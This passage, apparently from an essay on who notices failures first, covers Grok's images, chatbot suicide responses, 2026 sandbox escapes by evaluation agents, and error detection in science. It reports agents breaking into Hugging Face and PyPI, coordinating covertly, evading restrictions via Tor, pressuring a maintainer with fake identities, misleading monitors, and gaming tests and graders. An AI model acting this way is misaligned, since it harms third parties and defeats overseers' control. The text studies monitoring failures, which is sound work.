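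Complaints came from the people in the photographs. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued over explicit images of her. In an interview aired on PBS, she said that Grok had confirmed she did not consent and promised to stop, then produced more. A victim can prove that the system generated a particular image, but not how often it does so. Researchers at the nonprofit AI Forensics could estimate the frequency because the images were on a public network. They analysed 20,000 images that Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January and found that 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, according to Fortune (2026). Computer Weekly reports that more than half of the content in the study showed people in minimal attire. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the total number of sexual abuse images of children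 at 23,000 or more.

Reuters' *UK demands answers from Grok over AI misuse* (2026) reported an acknowledgement, posted on Grok's account on 2 January, that lapses in safeguards had led to images of minors in minimal clothing. Because the post came from the chatbot's account, it isn't clear that a member of staff wrote it. The UK's media regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. X had announced restrictions by mid-January, but Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, noted reports that on 15 January people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear.

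Journalists then tested the repair themselves. In a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis, they found that Grok's public account no longer produced as many sexualised images, but that the separate chatbot still made them on request. It did so even when told that the people shown were vulnerable or would feel humiliated. Anyone with an account could have run this test without the company's permission or records.

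The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* cites two people who said that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Staff had therefore identified the flaw well before it caused an incident. Like the junior researchers whose early warnings about Diederik Stapel had no effect, they would be missing from an outside count of who exposed the problem.

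Dangerous chatbot answers about suicide and self-harm are harder for outsiders to detect, because the conversations are private and the person in distress may not recognise the danger. Between 2024 and 2026 the press reported several suicides of people, often teenagers, who had confided in chatbots, sometimes over thousands of messages. Wrongful-death lawsuits followed, alleging that the products had inadequate safeguards. Mengesha and colleagues used this subject to test how much of a problem a database captures. They asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, American users who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025, of which six concerned individual people, three described safety tests, and three were general accounts covering many cases. The OECD's monitor had 77 matches, but only three separate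 cases remained after the team removed duplicates and general stories.

They estimated that there were around 4 million such conversations in 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The team applied this share to all chatbots and combined it with OpenAI's data on how often its models responded badly. Using that data probably inflates the total, because OpenAI measured bad responses on challenging conversations, where models are more likely to fail. But even if the estimate is 100 times too high, there were about 40,000 such conversations and only six entries about individual people.

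One of the three general accounts reported OpenAI's own statement. OpenAI had roughly 850 million weekly users by December 2025, and 0.15% of them is nearly 1.3 million people a week worldwide. In the database, an entry about more than a million people counts the same as an entry about one person.

The table lists these cases. "Noticed first" refers to the earliest person or group on record, though others may have noticed earlier.

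| Failure | Who noticed first | What the company already had | Key dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's excessive agreeableness | OpenAI's testers sensed a problem before release; users and staff recognised it afterwards | Testers' unease, set against good test results | Release 24–25 April 2025; company confirmed the problem 27 April; rollback began 28 April |
| Claude quality bugs | Users | Faulty answers on its servers, with limited staff access | Longest bug 5 August to 4 September 2025; post-mortem 17 September |
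| Claude Code's decline | Users | Tests showing that lower effort slightly reduced quality | Changes on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April 2026; last fix 20 April; post-mortem 23 April |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | X users | A similar episode in May 2025 | Posts on 8 July 2025; faulty update live for 16 hours; apology 11–12 July |
| Grok's sexualised images | Users who requested them, then victims | Reported warnings from X's safety teams | Images from late December 2025; acknowledgement 2 January 2026; restrictions by mid-January, with gaps |
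| Chatbot responses to suicidal users | Unclear; lawsuits and the press made cases public | Conversation records, and OpenAI's own measurements | Press reports from 2024; OpenAI's figures October 2025 |

### What only the developer can see

In the GPT-4o, Claude and Grok post cases, outsiders could describe the symptom, but only the company involved could trace the cause. A programmer who finds that Claude Code keeps repeating itself can't tell whether the model has changed, a server is faulty or the task is simply hard. Ezell and colleagues argue that public incident databases have the same limitation, because their entries usually lack the activity logs, system documentation and written reasoning needed to establish why an AI system acted as it did. Developers may be reluctant to release such sensitive material.

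Even with this access, a developer may not be sure of the cause. OpenAI suspected that GPT-4o began flattering users because of the combined effect of several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

Companies can also make a failure's cause harder for outsiders to identify by not announcing a change. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, and it later admitted that its release notes had too little information. A user who doesn't know about an update may put a strange answer down to chance, much as people on the ward in the hospital example blamed a tired doctor.

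Some failures may leave no symptom for a user to notice. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, wrote in its reasoning that it would cheat by skipping the tests meant to check its code. A customer who received only the finished program might think it worked. Someone with access to the reasoning could see the plan if the agent wrote it down. Ezell and colleagues also cite evidence that penalising a model for such thoughts during training can lead it to hide the behaviour.

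The developer is also better placed to find failures that show up only as a small change in an average, because it can run the same tasks thousands of times with and without a change. After the complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic removed individual lines from the assistant's instructions and tested the effect of each. The instruction to keep answers short had lowered performance by 3% on one evaluation. Anthropic had tested internally for weeks before release, with a narrower set of evaluations, and found no decline. A user could hardly have measured a drop that small, but Anthropic found it only because the complaints had prompted a wider search.

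Better tools may let developers find more of these faults before users do. During the same investigation, Anthropic ran its automated code review on the changes that had introduced the bug. Its Opus 4.7 model found the bug when given all the relevant code, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. But the engineers already knew which changes to check, and Anthropic didn't report in its post-mortem how many harmless changes the model would also have flagged.

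## The agent intrusions of 2026 and who noticed them first

A developer's main advantage over outsiders is its records, so it should find failures most easily while it is testing a model itself. Several incidents in 2026 show how well this works in practice. During training or evaluation, AI agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' computer systems, or tried to. No customer was using these models, but the targets were real. The developers had detailed logs of what the agents did, often including their written reasoning. Because the logs came from tests, the developers could read them without the privacy restrictions that had kept Anthropic's engineers from reading customers' conversations in 2025.

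### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

The largest incident involved ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran the benchmark in a sandbox meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from each other. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do. The agents could still download software packages from an internal store.

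The trouble started earlier, during training, when an agent that lacked a file left a note in the package store on 12 May asking whether another agent could upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into an improvised message board. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told or whether anyone acted.

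The message board lasted until July. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) uses OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference to date the start of training for a new, highly persistent model to 11 June. That model had access to the package store, and agents running on it later did most of the damage at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes reinforced the use of unofficial channels like the message board. Closing the board in May might therefore have changed what the model learned as well as what it could reach.

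On 27 June a security tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic search for open connections, inside the research network. The staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym run. They also saw that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator rights over the store the day before, and they kept them until 5 July.

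OpenAI doesn't explain this decision, but the nature of the test may have played a part. An agent probing a network would be worrying in most settings, but in a hacking test it can look like the test is working normally. But that wouldn't explain why agents that were supposed to work alone were leaving each other messages.

Late on 4 July the agents' heavy traffic made the package store unavailable. A second alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that an intruder had administrator-level control. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. On 6 July OpenAI reported the vulnerability to JFrog, which makes the store's software. Cybersecurity evaluations restarted on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

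OpenAI says that the leaders of its incident response did not know at that point about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Other responders had identified the message board eight days earlier.

### Hugging Face's unescalated alert

Agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production servers early on 11 July, and the break-in continued until 13 July. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the logs. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents on a shared message board between 8 and 13 July and about 700 in the attack. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Together the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

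There was plenty of evidence, much of it in readable English. But OpenAI's automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning had focused on internal coding work rather than research runs like these. The next alert in OpenAI's chronology came on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the detection came earlier that week. Software that uses a language model to sort security alerts had connected several signals and flagged the break-in. Hugging Face could tell that autonomous agents had carried out the attack, but it didn't know which model they ran on.

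The warning was slow to reach people. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* summarises Hugging Face's later and fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The software had correctly combined the signals into evidence of an attack, but it hadn't raised the alert's severity or paged the on-call staff. Hatagale says this delayed the response but doesn't say by how long. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* also credits the software with detecting the attack, and advises companies to set up escalation paths and hold drills.

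The attackers had moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day. OpenAI's three alerts also came on weekends, one on a Saturday and two on Sundays. Agents can work at full speed through a weekend, when the people who judge whether an alert matters may be away. But three dates are weak evidence of a pattern, and OpenAI doesn't blame staffing.

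Who found the failure depends on where it began. If it began with the attack on Hugging Face, Hugging Face's monitoring software detected it, which makes this external detection. If it began when agents used the package store to communicate and get onto the internet, the internal team found it in late May, about 46 days before the break-in. The two are arguably separate failures, because OpenAI had closed the earlier route and the agents found a new one in July. Still, the later agents were using the same store in much the same way.

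### How the two companies made the connection

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack, only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, its security tool flagged unusual activity involving internal accounts. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later.

On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. While dealing with its own break-in, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and come across the name of OpenAI's package server. The two companies then realised they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

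The agents triggered the 19 July alert by attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, an attack that OpenAI describes as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Without that attack, OpenAI might have learned of its role in the break-in only when Hugging Face followed up on the server name.

On 29 July, before most of this chronology was public, Forlini (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that if OpenAI had been fully unaware of what its agents were doing, this cast doubt on its ability to monitor them responsibly. OpenAI turned out to have been partly aware. Its staff had seen related behaviour three times before the attack, and each time the response was too limited to prevent what followed.

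The account of who noticed what inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues received more than a thousand transcripts, but the company's investigation process was outside the scope of their work, so their findings don't confirm how staff handled the earlier alerts. OpenAI's account is more credible because it includes several details that reflect badly on the company, such as the decision of 27 June.

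### What Anthropic found in its old logs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July. Staff stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day, after seeing transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day they had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Claude had been told each time that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left the connection open.

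Anthropic contacted all three on 27 July. The two it managed to reach hadn't noticed the activity.

In one of the incidents, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. The removal did not address the source of the package, which Anthropic traced to a Claude test only when it read its own logs.

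Those logs had already contained the evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted one exercise four times. In every run, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was a real company's system, and it continued the attack. In another exercise, a research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. None of these runs led to a report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to test the sandbox before an evaluation, with the model instructed to stop and report if it escapes. A similar instruction during the evaluations might have produced a warning in some of these runs, though in two of them Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

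Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring programme had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but its automated reviews generally covered only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Random sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. The three incidents took place in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance. Sampling the riskiest runs would work better, but Anthropic had thought these runs were sealed off from the internet, so it might not have counted them as risky.

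Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and was preparing to investigate the incidents. METR didn't find this incident itself, but Anthropic might not have gone back to those files without its investigation.

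Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first flagged the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This result is reassuring because a search that recovers every known case can at least detect cases of that kind. But the reviewer was an AI model, and Anthropic found that a different set of monitors, which judge agents by their written reasoning, would have missed the PyPI incident. The agent repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, which misled the monitors too. An AI reviewer might also miss an incident with an equally plausible excuse.

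In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had written that the targets were simulated. After more analysis, Anthropic decided that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that relying on the model's own statements had been a mistake.

### An alert that brought a quick response

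The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident a few days after OpenAI's announcement. AISI's *Incident Report* states that the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access to measure what they could do under realistic conditions.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes the evaluation team began reading the agent's activity. They found it had proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. It then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them, the earliest on 25 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's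 GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

AISI was also fortunate that the agent used Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions, because this triggered the alert. AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran, and its general security monitoring caught the traffic only after the fact. If the agent had kept to ordinary connections, the activity might have continued for longer.

Someone outside AISI may have noticed first. The agent created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve its code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI doesn't say whether the refusal or the test happened before its alert. A proposed change on GitHub is public, like a duplicated image in a published paper, so a stranger can judge it without access to the developer's logs.

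The table separates the time each failure took to notice from the time it then took to stop.

| Failure | Who noticed first | Time until noticed | Time from notice until stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' message board and internet access | Internal team, around 26 May | About two weeks from the first note | About eight weeks, with a partial fix on 5–6 July |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face's monitoring software | At most five days | Foothold removed by 16 July |
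| Anthropic's three incidents, from April | Anthropic's review, 23–24 July | About three to four months for the earliest | Evaluations stopped on 23 July |
| Anthropic's January incident | Anthropic staff, in August | About six to eight months | The run had already ended |
| AISI's agents, from 25 July | AISI's monitoring on 28 July, possibly after outsiders | Up to three days | About an hour |

### Warnings seen and set aside

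Anthropic lost time because nobody had looked, but most of OpenAI's delay came after somebody had, so the two problems need different remedies. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. However, OpenAI was assessing its own tool and already knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if the people who receive it act on it, and on 27 June responders investigated an alert and let the run continue.

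A new rule at OpenAI addresses that decision more directly. Teams that receive a page are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The June responders had traced the port sweep to real agents doing something nobody had intended, so they could hardly have called it a false positive. Under the new rule, the run would probably have stopped two weeks before the attack.

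These chronologies don't show how often such a rule would interrupt harmless runs. They list the alerts that turned out to matter, and OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts proved harmless. If, to take an invented figure, one alert in 200 comes before a real intrusion, a company that pauses every time will interrupt 199 harmless runs to stop one dangerous one. That may still be worthwhile, since a pause takes some time while an intrusion harms people who never agreed to the test. But frequent false alarms make reviewers more likely to dismiss a real one. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer.

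Acting early can require fairly little rework. In February Anthropic noticed that a model in training had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. This was one of several signs that the model was learning to please its graders rather than do the work. The company discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), by two researchers at Georgetown University, interprets the incidents with ideas from criminology and the study of accidents. Two of these ideas are that disasters have an incubation period in which warnings accumulate unrecognised, and that organisations can come to treat anomalies as normal. Both fit the weeks between late May and 11 July at OpenAI, although any disaster looks as if it had an incubation period once investigators know which warnings to pick out. OpenAI gives a more specific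 explanation, that the agents' behaviour didn't fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. The early warnings about Diederik Stapel's data also reached people with the authority to act, but data fabrication was already a familiar kind of misconduct.

### One disclosure and the searches that followed

Anthropic's incidents had been in its logs for months before OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. Other organisations can learn from a disclosure that a kind of failure is possible and roughly where to search for it. Similarly, in Alzheimer's research, sleuths' public comments on some of Sylvain Lesné's papers led others to look at the rest.

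The number of known incidents therefore depends partly on how hard people have looked. Most of these cases became public within a few weeks in July and August, which could give the impression of a sudden outbreak, though Anthropic's went back to January. Searches of old records don't account for every case, because Hugging Face and AISI both detected intrusions in July as they happened. Lemieux and Abouzeid caution that the record contains only what organisations observed and chose to disclose, so it can't show how often agents behave this way.

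It may also be too narrow. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite work by Cable and colleagues at an independent laboratory, who found that agents had probed public data providers for vulnerabilities as early as March, after ordinary ways of retrieving data failed. The agents were doing routine retrieval tasks, so a company that searched only its hacking tests would miss this behaviour.

A disclosure can also direct attention too narrowly. Anthropic first searched only the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it missed the January incident because it hadn't identified all such runs. AISI's agents began acting on the live internet on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had described models escaping a sealed environment, and AISI's was open by design, so the warning may not have seemed to apply. AISI says it had judged open access an acceptable risk with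 earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough.

Anthropic stopped its own cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and identified its three incidents on 24 July, one of them involving Mythos 5. AISI's agents began their unauthorised actions the next day, and most of the offending agents ran on the same model. Anthropic didn't publish its findings until 30 July, and neither its announcement nor AISI's mentions a private warning in between. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

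## What a finder must be able to see

OpenAI and Anthropic had logs of what their agents did, while Hugging Face saw only the effects on its own servers. People can find only the failures that leave a trace in the evidence they have. In science, this evidence is fairly clearly divided between the printed paper, which anyone can read, and the raw data, which far fewer people see. This has let researchers measure how much more people find when they have the data.

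### Pictures and arithmetic on the printed page

A reader who has only the paper can still check its images. Many biology papers include western blots, images in which proteins appear as dark bands. Two different samples shouldn't produce bands that match pixel for pixel, so a match suggests that someone used the same image twice. In *Misconduct Detection*, Brookes explains how he checks blots. Raising the contrast can reveal a seam where someone joined two images. Laying one band over another in a different colour shows whether they match. Tilting an old LCD monitor sometimes works too.

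A duplicated image may have its match in a different paper, where someone reading only one of the two can't notice it. Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025) planned to review treatments for brain injury after a type of stroke. Hundreds of compounds had apparently worked in animals although none works in patients, so the team became suspicious and checked the images instead. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* reports problems in 243 of 608 articles. In 133 of these, an image overlapped with one in another article. The team used Imagetwin, which compares images with a library of about 75 million others. Software also helps within a single paper. *A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports* identifies duplicated images in 115 of 715 papers, 41 of which a reviewer working by eye had missed.

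A duplicated image is weak evidence of fraud. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) describes a year-long trial in which the American Society for Microbiology used Imagetwin software to screen 2,627 accepted manuscripts and found duplications in 248, about 9%. (The article gives 3.9% because it divides by all 6,416 accepted manuscripts, including those without suitable images.) Most were accidents, such as a placeholder picture that nobody had replaced, and the journals withdrew only six acceptances. Staff checked each match by eye before writing to the authors, because the software can flag legitimate repeats, such as an enlarged detail beside the original image.

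Fabricators can avoid this kind of check by generating a new picture with AI, because there is no original to match. Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026) reports that detectors for such images are struggling to keep up.

A paper's reported numbers can also reveal an error. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) gives an invented example in which 28 students rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they believe that pigs can fly, and the reported average is 5.19. Each answer is a whole number, so the total must be one too. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, so the nearest possible totals are 145 and 146. But 145/28 rounds to 5.18 and 146/28 rounds to 5.21, so no set of 28 answers has an average that rounds to 5.19.

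The test works best with few participants. The average of 28 whole numbers, rounded to two decimal places, can have only 28 of the 100 possible decimal endings, so about 72% of random typing mistakes would produce an impossible figure. With 75 people, only 25% would, and with 100 or more the test can't detect any. Averaging several questions has the same effect as adding people, so 25 people who each answer five questions count as 125.

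Brown and Heathers could test 71 of 260 psychology articles, and 36 of those contained at least one impossible average. They requested the data behind the 21 most worrying articles and received it for nine. All nine contained reporting errors, but the causes included a spreadsheet formula that covered the wrong cells and sample sizes that ignored missing answers. In one case, Brown and Heathers had misread how an average was calculated. The other 12 articles could have had worse problems, but the printed numbers aren't enough to tell.

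Another check uses the tables that describe patients at the start of a randomised trial. Chance decides who gets which treatment, so the groups' average age or weight should differ by about as much as chance predicts. In 2012 the British anaesthetist John Carlisle found that one researcher's trials were very unlikely to have come from proper randomisation. According to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables*, the investigation that followed led to 172 retractions. The pattern became clear only across many trials by the same person, because odd averages in a single trial could arise by chance.

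### The records behind the paper

Carlisle later measured how much a reader misses by seeing only these printed summaries. As an editor at *Anaesthesia*, he examined all 526 randomised trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. He obtained a spreadsheet of each patient's measurements for 153 of them, and had only the manuscript and other published material for the other 373. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, found false data in 67 of the 153 (44%) and in 6 of the 373 (2%). He counted data as false if they had problems such as copied blocks of rows, impossible values or wrong calculations, whether or not anyone had intended to deceive. He judged 40 of the trials with spreadsheets (26%) to be fatally flawed, against 3 of those without (1%).

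The gap between 44% and 2% exaggerates the value of the spreadsheets, because at first Carlisle requested them only for trials that already looked suspicious. A fairer test came in spring 2019, when the journal began to request them routinely from authors in the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts. The share of all submitted trials in which he found false data rose from 4% (12 of 314) to 29% (61 of 212). The manuscripts are unlikely to have become seven times worse that spring, so the spreadsheets probably explain much of the rise.

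His suspicions had also been a poor guide to which trials to check. Before the change, he requested 16 spreadsheets, mostly because the printed averages looked odd, and eight (50%) contained false data. Afterwards, when most requests were routine, 59 of 137 (43%) did. Someone who asked for records only when the published summary looked wrong would have missed most of the problems.

Carlisle acknowledges that all of this rests on his judgement alone, and he wondered whether growing distrust of submissions from certain countries had influenced what he found. He probably also missed some false data, since he sometimes spotted it only on the second or third look. In one spreadsheet he didn't notice repeated sequences of numbers until the paper's fourth revision, and the authors then explained that a medical student had made the data up. Three trials by the same authors shared some participants,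 with details such as age or height changed. He saw this only when he looked at their spreadsheets together.

Editors have leverage when they ask for records because authors want to be published. Bramley (2024) reports in *Ask, and it shall be given you* that when Anaesthesia requested patient data for 68 trials under review, 59 teams (87%) supplied them. The request alone prompted six teams (9%) to report errors in their own manuscripts. A stranger who writes after publication has much less leverage, as Brown and Heathers found.

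But some authors post their data publicly, and outsiders can then run the same checks. *Addressing researcher fraud* credits the researchers Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson with work on posted and requested data that led to many retractions. Brookes describes a simple check, counting how often each last digit appears in the measurements. The digits should be spread roughly evenly, but someone typing invented numbers may favour certain keys. Brookes uses this check only on sets of more than 500 values, because small sets produce false alarms.

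### Language models that search for errors

Language models can run many of these checks on thousands of papers. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, in 2,500 published AI papers. It flagged an average of 4.7 per paper, most of them minor. The researchers checked 316 of the flags by hand and confirmed 263 (83%). They also planted 90 mistakes in papers they had co-written to measure how many the model would miss, and it found 60% of them.

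Later systems have done better on other papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested 12 AI reviewers on 357 errors they had planted in 30 recent preprints. The best reviewer in astrophysics was the researchers' own system, Skepthical, which caught 71% of the errors. The best in machine learning was GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions, which caught 81%. The choice of model made a large difference. Given the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%.

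Zubeldia and colleagues also ran each reviewer on clean copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. But across the stronger systems, 30% of the complaints about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, so an editor would need a mathematician to tell which ones were valid.

Some errors can be found only by reading another document, such as a source that a paper misreports. Skepthical always fetches the cited papers, and it caught 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics. Anthropic's Claude Code, which could have downloaded the same papers but never did, came next with 27%. In machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better, fetching the sources gave no clear advantage.

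Missing information is harder still to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and others by deleting it. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. In one paper, he deleted the statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and had reported every measure they took. Without these, a reader can't rule out that they ran many analyses and published only the flattering ones. Nothing in the remaining text looks wrong, so a reviewer has to know what should be there and ask for it.

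Combining different systems helped here, but it helps less when the systems make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that together they were worth about two independent votes.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms. The system that found 71 errors made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody has checked how many of the other comments were right. This matters because models can report errors very readily. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that three models, when asked whether articles contained clear errors, answered yes for most of them. Those answers may often have been correct, since Bianchi and colleagues' program flagged at least one mistake in 99% of papers. But a test that almost every paper fails can't help an editor decide which ones to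 investigate.

A model can also work with the underlying data. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that tried to reproduce 2,190 claims from 20 papers and reproduced 1,694 (77%). Of the 420 outright failures, 251 came from problems with the data and 48 from the agent's own mistakes, so a person still has to work out who was wrong when a reproduction fails.

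Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and nobody knows what proportion of real errors these systems catch. But they make it easy to read a paper closely for mistakes that are visible in it, which used to depend on a few determined volunteers.

### Who can see what in an AI system

People who use or examine an AI system also have different amounts of evidence.

| Who | What they can see | What they can establish |
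|---|---|---|
| A single user | Their own conversations or the decision they received | That a particular answer was wrong, if they know the right one |
| An outside researcher with normal access | Answers to as many prompts as they can send, and anything public | How often the system fails on those prompts, and whether changing one detail changes the answer |
| An auditor with logs | Records of real use by many people, perhaps including the system's written reasoning | How often a failure happened in practice, and sometimes whom it affected |
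| The developer | Logs, updates, training records and internal tests | Often the cause, by running the system again with one change removed |

An outside researcher's main limitation is that test prompts aren't real use. A researcher can ask a chatbot a thousand questions about suicide and count the bad answers, but can't easily recreate what it would say to a particular teenager after months of conversation. Public output, such as Grok's images on X, avoids this problem. An auditor with logs can read real conversations, but only those the agreement with the developer covers.

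The developer sees more of the system than anyone else, but other people sometimes see more of a failure. In the invented hospital case, the developer's logs would have contained every faulty discharge letter, but the pharmacist could recognise the mistake because they knew the usual dose. Similarly, an employer knows how the people it hired turned out, while the company that sold it the hiring software may know only their scores.

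### One conversation or thousands

When Grok praised Hitler, a single post was enough to show that something had gone wrong. Other failures are just as obvious but happen rarely. *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale* (2026) uses a general rule for rare events. If something occurs at rate p, someone needs to look at about 3/p cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one of every 10,000 conversations, someone would need to see about 30,000 conversations, which would take a person who has five a day about 16 years. A researcher could send 30,000 prompts automatically, but they would have to be the kind that trigger the fault.

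If a million people each have one conversation a day, about 100 will get the dangerous answer daily. Each will see it once and may well dismiss it as a fluke. Users can find this sort of failure if they have somewhere to compare what they have seen, as readers of scientific papers do on PubPeer.

Some failures, however, don't show up in any single case. Suppose a company uses an AI filter to screen job applications, and it rejects 12% of one group and 10% of another, although the groups are equally qualified. The number of applicants needed from each group to detect the difference is approximately:

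n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.12 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.90] / (0.12 − 0.10)²

This comes to 7.84 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or roughly 3,800. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting this one if it is real. Because the gap is squared in the denominator, halving it would roughly quadruple the number needed.

A rejected applicant has one result, far short of 7,600, and that result probably isn't wrong. Of every 12 people the filter rejects in the worse-treated group, ten would also have been rejected at the other group's rate. Pooling the results of 100 applicants from each group wouldn't help much. They would expect 12 rejections against 10, but more than a third of the time, chance alone would make the worse-treated group look as well treated as the other, or better. Yet if 100,000 people from each group applied, the filter would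 reject 2,000 more people from the worse-treated group.

Even the employer might not notice the gap, because with 1,000 applicants from each group it would have only about a 30% chance of detecting it. A company that sells the filter to many employers could combine their results, as could an auditor with the company's logs, but only if the records show which group each applicant belongs to. They would also need data on qualifications, because in practice the groups' qualifications may differ, so a gap in rejection rates alone doesn't prove that the filter is unfair.

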